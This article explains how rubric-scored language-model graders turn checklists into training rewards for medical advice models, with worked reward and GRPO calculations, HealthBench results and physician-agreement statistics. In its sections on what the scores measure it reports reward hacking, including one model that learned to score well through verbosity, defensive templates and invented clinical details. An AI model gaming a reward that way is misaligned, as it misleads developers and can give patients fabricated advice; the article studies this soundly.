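# Rubric-Scored LLM Graders as Training Rewards for Medical, Legal and Financial Advice

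## What is a rubric-scored grader, and how does its score become a reward?

A rubric-scored grader is a language model that scores another model's answer against a written list of criteria. Developers first used such graders to test models. Since 2025 they have also used them for training, where the score becomes a reward and the model shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. Research papers often call the grader a judge or a verifier, and the trained model the policy.

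Rubric-scored graders are used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on numerical scores instead of example answers. The model writes an answer, something assigns it a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. In arithmetic and programming, the reward is easy to compute because a short program can compare the model's final figure with the known solution or run its code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits it with much of the recent progress in models that reason step by step.

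### Why advice needs a written standard

No such program exists for advice. In a worked example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of a medical benchmark, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin. She is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. Many different replies would serve her well, and a reply can be accurate about the drug but leave out the warning signs she most needs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say the quality of an open-ended answer depends on factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning, all at once. A question about an eviction notice or a pension transfer also has many possible good answers and no final figure to compare them with.

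Developers had two ways around this before rubrics. The older one is the reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It needs many human comparisons, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it tends to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting. Its standard of quality is also encoded in its parameters, where nobody can read or edit it. The newer way was to show a general-purpose language model the question and the answer and ask for a mark from 1 to 10. That is cheap and works for any subject, but Wolfe lists several known biases. Graders favour long answers and their own answers, bunch their marks around a few values, and struggle to assess answers to questions they could not have solved themselves. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubric research, attributes the unreliability to prompts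 that do not specify what counts as good, which leave the grader to apply whatever standard it learned in training.

A rubric can help a grader pick the better of two answers, but the effect varies by task. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a grader on ten sets of comparisons, and its average accuracy rose from 64.9 percent without a rubric to 71.3 percent with one. Nearly half of that gain came from one set on following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2 to 42.5 percent. On ordinary chat, the rubric lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 79.6 percent. None of the ten sets tests professional advice. Gunjal and colleagues ran a medical version, in which graders compared answers that practitioners had approved with altered copies. The rubric raised accuracy for graders of every size tested, and small graders gained most.

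Rubrics come from schools, where they tell examiners which aspects of an essay to assess and what strong or weak work looks like on each. Their first use in AI training is harder to date. Wolfe names two safety methods as forerunners, Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, in which a model applies written principles directly. Safety rules change often, and collecting new human preferences after every change is slow and expensive, so it made sense to give a model the text of the rules. Wolfe doubts that any single paper introduced rubrics, since graders' instructions grew more detailed over the years. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) date the shift from using rubrics for evaluation to using them as rewards to 2025. Later work on medical advice most often builds on *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI.

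### What a rubric contains and who writes it

One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' training set grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. Applying the dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each carry the top weight of 5. An answer earns 4 more for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and 3 for setting out the arithmetic. A criterion with a weight of −1 covers answers that give the full calculated dose and leave out the risk of overcorrection.

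A grader needs little medical knowledge to apply most of this rubric. It has to find a recommendation of about 150 in the text. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a person or a model can judge it without specialist knowledge. The expertise is then in the rubric rather than the grader, so it matters a great deal who writes the rubric.

The most careful rubrics come from practitioners. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which most medical work of this kind uses as its benchmark. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and was built with the help of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own criteria, and Chen and colleagues count 48,562 in total. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals (482 conversations), global health (1,097) and responding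 under uncertainty (1,071). Inspect Evals also breaks the criteria down by type: 39 percent concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, 16 percent awareness of context, 8 percent communication and 4 percent following instructions. The diabetes rubric, for instance, gives 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and deducts 8 if the answer "fabricates additional clinical information".

Two subsets of HealthBench recur in the literature. One contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations. The other, the consensus subset, contains 3,671 conversations and only 34 criteria, each describing a critical behaviour on which physicians strongly agreed. It exists because a criterion written by one physician may reflect that physician's habits. Scores on the consensus subset contain less of this noise but cover far fewer aspects of an answer.

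Law and finance have collections of expert-written rubrics too. Chen and colleagues cite PRBench and ProfBench, for which professionals wrote the criteria without help from language models, but call this approach prohibitively expensive. Most training therefore uses rubrics written by models.

Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o questions with reference answers and asked for 7 to 20 criteria per question. Their medical set has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Training on model-written rubrics worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics when the rubric-writing model had seen the reference answer, and clearly worse when it hadn't.

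Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, went for scale. Their collection holds about 110,000 questions with rubrics, 27.1 percent of them medical, and a medical question has more than 30 criteria on average. They built it in three stages:

1. A model drafts criteria from the question and a sample answer, under written principles for what makes a usable criterion.
2. A model merges the drafts of several different models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so that one model's preferences do not set the standard.
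3. A model compares two of the best answers and adds harder criteria that separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

The third stage keeps strong models from scoring full marks on everything. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, averaged about 0.6 out of 1.

*OpenRubrics* starts from pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. A model writes criteria that would explain each preference. Some are hard rules taken from the question, and others are broader principles such as sound reasoning. A filter then drops any rubric that fails to lead the same model to the preferred answer. The collection covers about 35,700 instructions. In its medical part, the preferences came from two existing reward models, not from clinicians, so those rubrics describe the preferences of the kind of scorer they are meant to improve on. Unlike the other collections, *OpenRubrics*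 doesn't weight its criteria, and its grader picks the better of two answers instead of adding up points.

### From verdicts to a reward

A round of training with a rubric goes as follows.

1. The developer takes a question from the training set, together with its rubric.
2. The trained model writes several answers to that question. Some randomness in the choice of words makes them differ. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per question, Li and colleagues 8.
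3. The grader receives the question, one answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no. It repeats this for every criterion and every answer.
4. A formula turns the verdicts on each answer into a single number.
5. An algorithm compares the numbers and adjusts the trained model, which then moves on to the next questions.

The third step is the most expensive. Grading sixteen answers against 7.5 criteria takes 120 verdicts for one question, and with RubricHub's medical rubrics even eight answers take more than 240. Price and speed therefore strongly influence which grader is chosen. Li and colleagues rejected the largest grader they tried because it was several times slower than the others, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as one reason weak graders remain a common choice.

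For the fourth step Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that handles both desirable and undesirable properties. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, positive if the criterion describes something good and negative if it describes something bad. Write $g_k = 1$ if the grader finds that the criterion holds for the answer, and $g_k = 0$ if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

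The score is the total weight of the good things the answer does and the bad things it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Every weight is counted as positive. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it can be compared across questions with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues note that automatic checking is the special case with one criterion of weight 1 and a program in place of the grader.

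Suppose a man of 58 writes that he has felt pressure in his chest for twenty minutes, that it is spreading to his left arm, and that he wonders whether to take an antacid. An invented rubric for his question might have four criteria with weights of +4, −3, +2 and +1, which total 10. The trained model writes four answers, and the grader returns these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
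|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance at once | +4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| States that the pain is probably indigestion | −3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Explains that these symptoms can mean a heart attack | +2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Tells him not to drive himself to hospital | +1 | no | yes | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.7** | **0.7** | **0.5** |

Answer A gets 4 points for the ambulance, 2 for the explanation and 3 for not blaming indigestion, for a total of 9 out of 10. Answer B does everything right but then adds that it is probably indigestion, so it loses 3 points. Answer C says only that he should call an ambulance. Answer D warns of a heart attack but suggests seeing a doctor in the morning, and it still gets half the maximum reward. An empty reply would get 0.3 because it doesn't blame indigestion.

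HealthBench uses a slightly different formula, subtracting the penalties and dividing by the positive points only, here 7. The four answers would then score 0.86, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.29, and an empty reply would score 0. A score can also fall below zero. When a training reward is compared with a HealthBench score, the same verdicts therefore yield different numbers.

Some developers avoid negative weights. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a yes always counts in the response's favor. In their additive runs, they also replaced the fine-grained weights with four fixed values: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for a pitfall, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Li and colleagues dropped penalties after a comparison in which the model trained on positive criteria alone scored 66.2 on HealthBench, compared with 63.2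 when penalties were included. They attribute the difference to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria. This is somewhat worrying for medicine, where much of the danger comes from what an answer should never contain.

### From rewards to an update

The fifth step usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. Earlier practice was to use a second network to estimate how good an answer to expect from the model, then judge the actual answer against that estimate. GRPO drops this network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question.

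For each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$, GRPO computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The four chest-pain answers have a mean reward of 0.7, and their differences from it are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. The squared differences average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This calculation follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squares by the number of answers. Software that divides by one fewer gives ±1.22 instead, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all four rewards are equal.

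The algorithm then applies each answer's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer. The tokens of answer A become more probable and those of answer D less probable. Answers B and C have no effect because their scores are exactly at the mean. A cap keeps each step small. Li and colleagues used DAPO, a descendant of GRPO. In their runs, it stopped raising the probability of a token in a good answer once that probability had risen by 28 percent in that round, and stopped lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it had fallen by 20 percent. *DeepSeekMath* adds a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, but Li and colleagues switched it off.

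Only the comparison within the group counts, so in this example HealthBench's scores of 0.86, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.29 lead to the same four advantages as the other formula's scores. The absolute level of the rewards doesn't matter either. The model learns nothing from four answers with equal scores, whether they are all good or all bad.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 also produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, although the answers hardly differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. With a rubric, one verdict can therefore decide an entire update. If four answers all resemble answer A, and the grader credits only one of them with the advice not to drive, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9,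 0.9 and 0.9. The advantages are then about +1.73 for the credited answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The criterion is worth only a tenth of the rubric, but it produces a stronger push than the whole gap between calling an ambulance and waiting until morning, even if the grader misread the answer.

### Additive and holistic scoring

The scoring described so far is additive, meaning that the grader judges each criterion separately and a fixed formula adds up the weights. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also describe implicit aggregation, a form of holistic scoring in which the grader sees the whole rubric at once, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and returns a single mark from 1 to 10. That mark, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the reward. The older practice of asking for a mark without a rubric, which they used as their baseline, is also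 holistic.

Holistic and additive scoring can disagree about the same answer. A holistic grader might give answer D a 2 out of 10 because nothing makes up for failing to send the man to hospital. Additive scoring cannot give that failure extra weight in this way, because its weights were fixed before anyone saw the answer. But a developer who doubts an additive score can look up which verdict caused it, whereas a holistic score does not show what each criterion contributed.

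Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from holistic scoring with a rubric, which beat the rubric-free baseline on HealthBench by up to 31 percent in relative terms. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the developer. In work on evaluation, Chen and colleagues found that when a task demands completeness, a grader that uses a detailed rubric to give one overall verdict can outperform one that checks each item separately, because checking item by item makes it harder to notice what is missing from the answer as a whole. Additive scoring is still common, and both RubricHub and Mahmoud and colleagues use it in their training runs.

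Under either kind of scoring, the reward is a proxy for good advice. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the advice, or while making it worse. This can happen because, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress, training optimises the model to pass the rubric as judged by one particular grader, and the advice improves only as far as that grader's judgements track its quality.

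## How much do medical models improve when trained on rubric scores?

Training on rubric scores raises HealthBench scores substantially, especially for small models, but changes medical exam scores little. Clinicians have rarely read the trained models' answers.

### Gains on HealthBench

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports a gain of up to 31 percent over rubric-free marking for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Gunjal and colleagues trained the model on their own medical question set, and GPT-4o mini graded its answers in both training and the final test.

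In a smaller experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations, tested on 1,000 others and varied only the source of the training signal:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4 |
| Plain mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Mark from 1 to 10, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
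| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the grader a good answer, without a rubric, produced about two thirds of the improvement from 23.9 to 35.9, and the rubric added the rest. So part of the apparent benefit of rubrics comes from having a good answer to work from.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on only 2,082 medical dialogues, with about 12 criteria for each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the criteria, using HealthBench rubrics for similar cases as examples. Qwen3-30B graded the model's answers during training, and GPT-4.1 graded the trained model on HealthBench Hard, the benchmark's difficult subset. Training raised the score from 7.0 to 27.5, compared with 13.2 for GPT-4.1's own answers. With 28,000 dialogues, the score reached 37.3.

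More attempts by the untrained model would not have closed the gap. Even its best answer out of 40 typically scored about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trained model's best typically scored above 0.85. Wang and colleagues conclude that training enabled the model to meet criteria it could not meet before.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) address the cost of writing rubrics in *Health-SCORE*. They took physicians' criteria for one HealthBench theme, tasks with health data such as lab results and clinical notes, and grouped the ones that test for the same thing. After some manual cleaning, they had 29 reusable criteria, one of which is that an answer should not invent clinical information. For each new question, a language model picks the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average. Qwen3-8B scored much higher with this selection (0.345) than when all 29 criteria applied to every question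 (0.051).

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B this way and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers against the physicians' original criteria. Both models did about as well as copies trained on rubrics that physicians had written for each question, and better than copies trained on generic criteria or on rubrics written by GPT-4.1. They also scored higher on CSEDB, a Chinese clinical safety benchmark with its own rubrics. Yang and colleagues argue that the method saves money but do not estimate how much, and they ran each configuration only once. The 29 criteria also condense work that physicians had already done, so a field without such a body of work would have to pay for it first.

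The most modest result comes from a heart-disease study, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026). The team used half of the heart-related questions from Gunjal and colleagues' collection to teach Qwen3-14B by example and the other half for rubric training. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers in both training and testing. On 500 heart-related HealthBench conversations, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502, close to the grader's own score of 0.508.

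The baseline is the model before either training stage, so the gain includes any improvement from teaching by example. The reward formula also made a large difference. Accuracy reached 0.502 with a formula that gives a bonus for meeting most of a long rubric, but only 0.396 with Gunjal and colleagues' additive scoring and 0.412 with their holistic scoring. The bonus reflects the view that meeting 17 of 18 criteria is a greater achievement than meeting five of five.

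Companies have reported even higher scores. According to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Baichuan, no model scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard when the subset came out. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reported a score of 44.4 for the successor to the M2 model. In November 2026, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, reported 51.5 for KMed-31B, up from 23.8 for Google's Gemma-4-31B, the model it was based on. GPT-5-mini did the scoring, and Claude Opus 5 scored 42.3 in the same test. Claude Opus 5 did better than KMed-31B, by 69.2 to 59.2, on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians.

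Rubric rewards account for only part of NAVER's gain. The company first trained the model on 50,000 answers from a stronger model, Kimi-K3, and later merged it with models trained on exam questions.

### Why developers choose the method

The main attraction of rubric-scored LLM graders is that no clinician has to grade answers during training. Before the main training run, Wang and colleagues had the untrained model write eight answers to each of 2,082 questions to find out which questions were too easy. The questions had 25,020 criteria in total, so grading the answers took about 200,000 verdicts. A physician spending ten seconds on each verdict would have needed more than 550 hours.

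The computing requirements are modest too. Yang and colleagues report using about 30 GPU-hours in total, and Ahmadi and colleagues' model runs on a single workstation card. Small models matter in medicine because, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* points out, hospitals are often not allowed to send patient data outside the institution.

Readable criteria also let a developer see what has improved. In Wang and colleagues' results, the score for emergency referrals rose from 9.3 to 39.9, while the score for tasks with health data rose only from 0 to 6.2. A developer who finds a recurring fault in a model's answers can add a criterion that penalizes it. Baichuan's team does this during training, using criteria that a model drafts and human experts review.

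### What the scores measure

When the same grader scores both the training and test answers, a higher test score can mean that the model gives better advice or that it better fits what that grader tends to score highly. The main results of Gunjal and colleagues and of Ahmadi and colleagues could be explained either way.

Wang and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the training with different graders and having GPT-OSS-120B score every resulting model. The untrained model scored 7.2. Training with Qwen3-30B as grader raised this to 17.9, and training with GPT-OSS-20B, from a different family of models, raised it to 17.2. Even when the 4-billion-parameter model graded itself, it reached 13.6. Because the gains carried over from one grader to another, they are unlikely to come only from one grader's quirks.

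These gains could still come from the rubrics. Wang and colleagues used HealthBench criteria as examples for their rubrics, and Yang and colleagues derived their 29 rubrics from HealthBench criteria. Other studies train on HealthBench directly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing, and *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on conversations outside the hard subset and tests on that subset. The model has not seen the test questions, but it has trained on the same kind of checklist. Such a test can show that a model has learned what HealthBench's physicians usually look for, but it cannot detect faults that their criteria do not cover.

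The breakdown by type of criterion gives some idea of what the models learn. In Wang and colleagues' main run on HealthBench Hard, the scores changed as follows:

| Type of criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 38.1 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 16.8 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 31.8 |
| Following instructions | 45.0 | 43.7 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 45.3 |

The trained model covers far more of the listed points and is somewhat more accurate, but it communicates worse. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to safety requirements in the rubrics. Length may also affect the scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* notes that longer answers tend to meet more criteria, but it does not adjust its headline scores for this. Baichuan's team found a more serious problem in its earlier model, which had learned to score well through verbosity, defensive templates and invented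 details.

### Exams as a second test

Multiple-choice exams have an answer key, so their scores don't depend on a rubric or a grader's taste. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *ConRub-Med*. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,166 questions, most of them medical, using only rubric criteria that three different models had proposed independently. Qwen3-32B graded the training answers, and GPT-4.1 scored the HealthBench test. The table compares their results with NAVER's. MedXpertQA contains difficult questions from licensing and specialty exams. The figures for Qwen3-32B are Zhu and colleagues' results as reported in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

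| Starting model | Study | HealthBench Hard | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Zhu and colleagues | 6.3 → 39.0 | 16.6 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Zhu and colleagues | 9.5 → 33.2 | 22.4 → 17.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, answering directly | *KMed-31B Technical Report* | 23.0 → 41.9 | 53.9 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning first | *KMed-31B Technical Report* | 23.8 → 51.5 | 58.6 → 58.6 |

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, slightly above the 37.7 of GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models that had written its training criteria. But on MedXpertQA the small model scored 17.0 and GPT-5 Mini 45.1, so the two probably don't give equally good medical advice. On other medical exams, the small model's score rose from 57.5 to 59.1 on MedMCQA and fell from 76.4 to 71.8 on PubMedQA.

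Merging with the exam-trained models protected NAVER's exam scores. When NAVER instead trained a single model on all the tasks together, that model kept 89 percent of the gain on HealthBench Hard but lost about 3 points on MedXpertQA.

*Rubrics as Rewards* also reports a 7 percent relative gain on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. The models tested had trained on science rubrics, so the result is weak evidence about medical models. Zhu and colleagues' small model improved from 42.0 to 59.4 on the same exam after mostly medical training. This gain is surprisingly large, and it comes from a single training run.

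The advice may have improved even though exam scores stayed flat. A model can learn to ask about other medication, or to send someone with chest pain to hospital, without learning any new cardiology, and an exam would not measure that change. But the flat scores are evidence against treating a fivefold rise on HealthBench Hard as a fivefold rise in medical competence.

### What clinicians have read

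In most of these studies, the experts reviewed the rubrics rather than the trained models' answers. Two medical experts in Zhu and colleagues' study rated 99.3 percent of the final criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86 to 87 percent of criteria from a single model. A physician working with Wang and colleagues found 90.7 percent of the criteria for 60 cases clinically meaningful. The physician also checked answers against the criteria, but those answers came from an untrained Qwen3-30B.

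Baichuan compared its model with practising physicians on 303 simulated cases. The model scored 74.9 for taking the patient's history, more than 20 points above the physicians. GPT-4.1 determines the score by checking how many items from a list of about 29 come up in the conversation. This favours asking about everything, which an experienced physician may see no need to do.

Ahmadi and colleagues had a clinician review 56 of their trained model's answers to heart-related questions. The clinician found 34 (60.7 percent) acceptable and another 9 acceptable with minor issues, and labeled only one "unsafe", which is the basis for the abstract's statement that fewer than 2 percent were unsafe. On a separate scale, however, the clinician rated the potential harm from 8 of the 56 answers (14.3 percent) as serious or life-threatening if the patient acted on them without further advice.

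The clinician found one factual error across the 56 answers. The most common fault was failing to ask for missing information (9 answers), and 5 answers left out a needed emergency referral. The clinician saw no answers from the untrained model, so the review doesn't show whether training made these faults less common.

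## How closely do LLM graders agree with clinicians?

Clinicians have checked LLM graders more often than they have checked the models trained on the graders' scores. On yes-or-no criteria, good graders agree with a physician about as well as a second physician does. This standard is lower than it sounds, because physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. The checks also didn't include answers from models trained with the grader being checked.

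### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two raters match, is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Borgohain and Mariathas report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) that the physicians who checked answers for HealthBench marked 77 percent of criteria as met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore agree with them 77 percent of the time.

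Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if two raters each answered yes or no at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two physicians judge the same 400 criteria. Each marks 77 percent as met, and they agree on 77.5 percent:

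| | Physician B: met | Physician B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician A: met** | 263 | 45 |
| **Physician A: not met** | 45 | 47 |

By chance, the two physicians would both say yes on 0.77 × 0.77 = 59.3 percent of the criteria and both say no on 0.23 × 0.23 = 5.3 percent, so they would agree on 64.6 percent. With observed agreement of 77.5 percent, kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. Their agreement is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

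If a grader replaces physician B and physician A is treated as correct, the grader credits 45 of the 92 criteria that the answers failed to meet, a false positive rate of 49 percent. It also wrongly rejects 45 of the 308 criteria that the answers did meet, or 15 percent. The grader therefore misses about half of all failures, even though its raw agreement with physician A is 77.5 percent. In training, each false positive rewards an answer for something it doesn't do.

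Medical studies often report macro-F1, which gives the rarer and more common verdicts equal weight. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of times the two raters gave that verdict. In the example, F1 is 526/616 = 0.85 for "met" and 94/184 = 0.51 for "not met", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.68. The grader that always returns "met" scores 0.87 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. Kappa and macro-F1 figures aren't comparable, since the example's table gives a kappa of 0.36 and a macro-F1 of 0.68.

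*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On criteria where physicians agreed with one another, a grader that marked every criterion as met matched them 85.2 percent of the time but caught none of the failures. The team tested five graders on 6,853 physician-labelled items and chose an open model with the best balance between wrongly marking criteria as met and wrongly marking them as unmet. GPT-5 was too strict, and the share of criteria it marked as met was nearly 19 percentage points lower than the physicians' share.

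GPT-5 is miscalibrated here, meaning that its average score differs from the clinicians' average. Calibration doesn't determine agreement on individual answers, because a strict grader may still rank answers correctly and one with the right average may rank them badly.

### How much physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the verdicts OpenAI gathered to check HealthBench's grader. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one of the 34 consensus criteria. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1 percent of the cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases, even though HealthBench's physicians had selected these criteria as widely accepted.

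GPT-4.1, the benchmark's original grader, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues on the same cases. By this measure, both graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

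But even an ideal grader would fall well short of 1 on this measure, because when two physicians disagree about a case, any verdict is wrong according to one of them. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians. They may be right, but we can't tell from the score alone. A grader that errs only on cases that divide physicians could have the same macro-F1 as one that errs on cases where they all agree, though the second would be a much worse source of rewards. This is a good reason to report contested and uncontested cases separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas recommend.

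The identity of the physician explained 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and the identity of the criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement did not come from a group of unusually harsh or lenient physicians.

The 81.8 percent includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because the statistical model had no separate term for the answer. The kappa of 0.36 allows a rough estimate of each part. It implies that two physicians share about 36 percent of the variation. The criterion accounts for 16 of those points, which leaves about 20 for real differences between answers. The other 60 or so of the 82 points would then come from physicians judging the same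 answer differently.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of disagreement. The physicians' specialties, the wording of the criteria and the length of the answers explained little or none of it. Rewriting the criteria would therefore probably settle few disputes.

Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. They disagreed on 1.9 percent of cases where the pass rate was above 94 percent, and on 38.5 percent where it was below half. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the researchers calculated the pass rate, their measure of quality, from the same verdicts, and a rate near 50 percent requires some disagreement. When they left the case in question out of the quality measure, quality explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

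Physicians also disagreed more often when information was missing. They disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2 percent of cases without uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4 percent, almost the same as without uncertainty. Physicians seem to cope well with open medical questions, but they may fill gaps in a patient's story with different assumptions.

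Borderline verdicts matter especially in training. GRPO learns only from differences between answers, so each update depends on the criteria whose verdicts vary across answers. These are likely to include many that physicians would also disagree on.

Small disagreements can also add up to large differences in score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of criteria. Their kappa was 0.512, well above the 0.36 in the example, because "met" and "not met" were more evenly balanced and chance agreement was only about 50 percent. Yet the scores based on their verdicts differed by an average of 0.235 per answer, where full marks are 1. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes much of this noise from a benchmark result, but a training update has only a handful of answers to compare.

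### A test with ten physicians

When only two physicians rate a case and they disagree, there is no majority to compare either of them with. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians rate the same answers. Their benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 exam-style questions in German, each with one blank to fill in, such as the name of a hormone. Five language models answered every question. The physicians saw a reference answer and marked each reply correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. All ten rated the answers to a core set of 200 questions.

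Although this task is far simpler than judging a page of advice, the physicians' mean pairwise kappa was only 0.612, with raw agreement of 84.1 percent.

To test the graders, Philipp and colleagues compared each one with the majority verdict of the ten physicians. For a fair human reference, they compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. That gave a kappa of 0.709. It is higher than 0.612 because a majority vote cancels out much of the inconsistency of individuals. The table shows the reference and five of the nine graders:

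| Rater | Kappa | Raw agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One physician against the other nine | 0.709 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.558 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2 |

The best grader nearly matched the physicians, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be as good as a physician or noticeably worse. Philipp and colleagues caution that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts weaker evidence. It counts a grader as acceptable if the confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes the physicians' mean, or if the grader does at least as well as the lower quartile of physicians. The first condition is easier to meet with a smaller sample, because the interval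 is wider.

The gap between the best and the smallest graders matters because developers often use small graders in training to save money. A good result for Gemini 3 Flash doesn't show how well a grader with 4 billion parameters would do. Combining graders didn't help much, since the best five-model majority vote reached 0.695, barely above Gemini 3 Flash alone.

A small model trained specifically to grade may work better. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter grader partly on HealthBench cases where two physicians had agreed. On 285 Chinese cases, its grades matched physicians' with a macro-F1 of 0.765, close to GPT-5.1's 0.775. The older GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.815, so newer models are not necessarily better graders.

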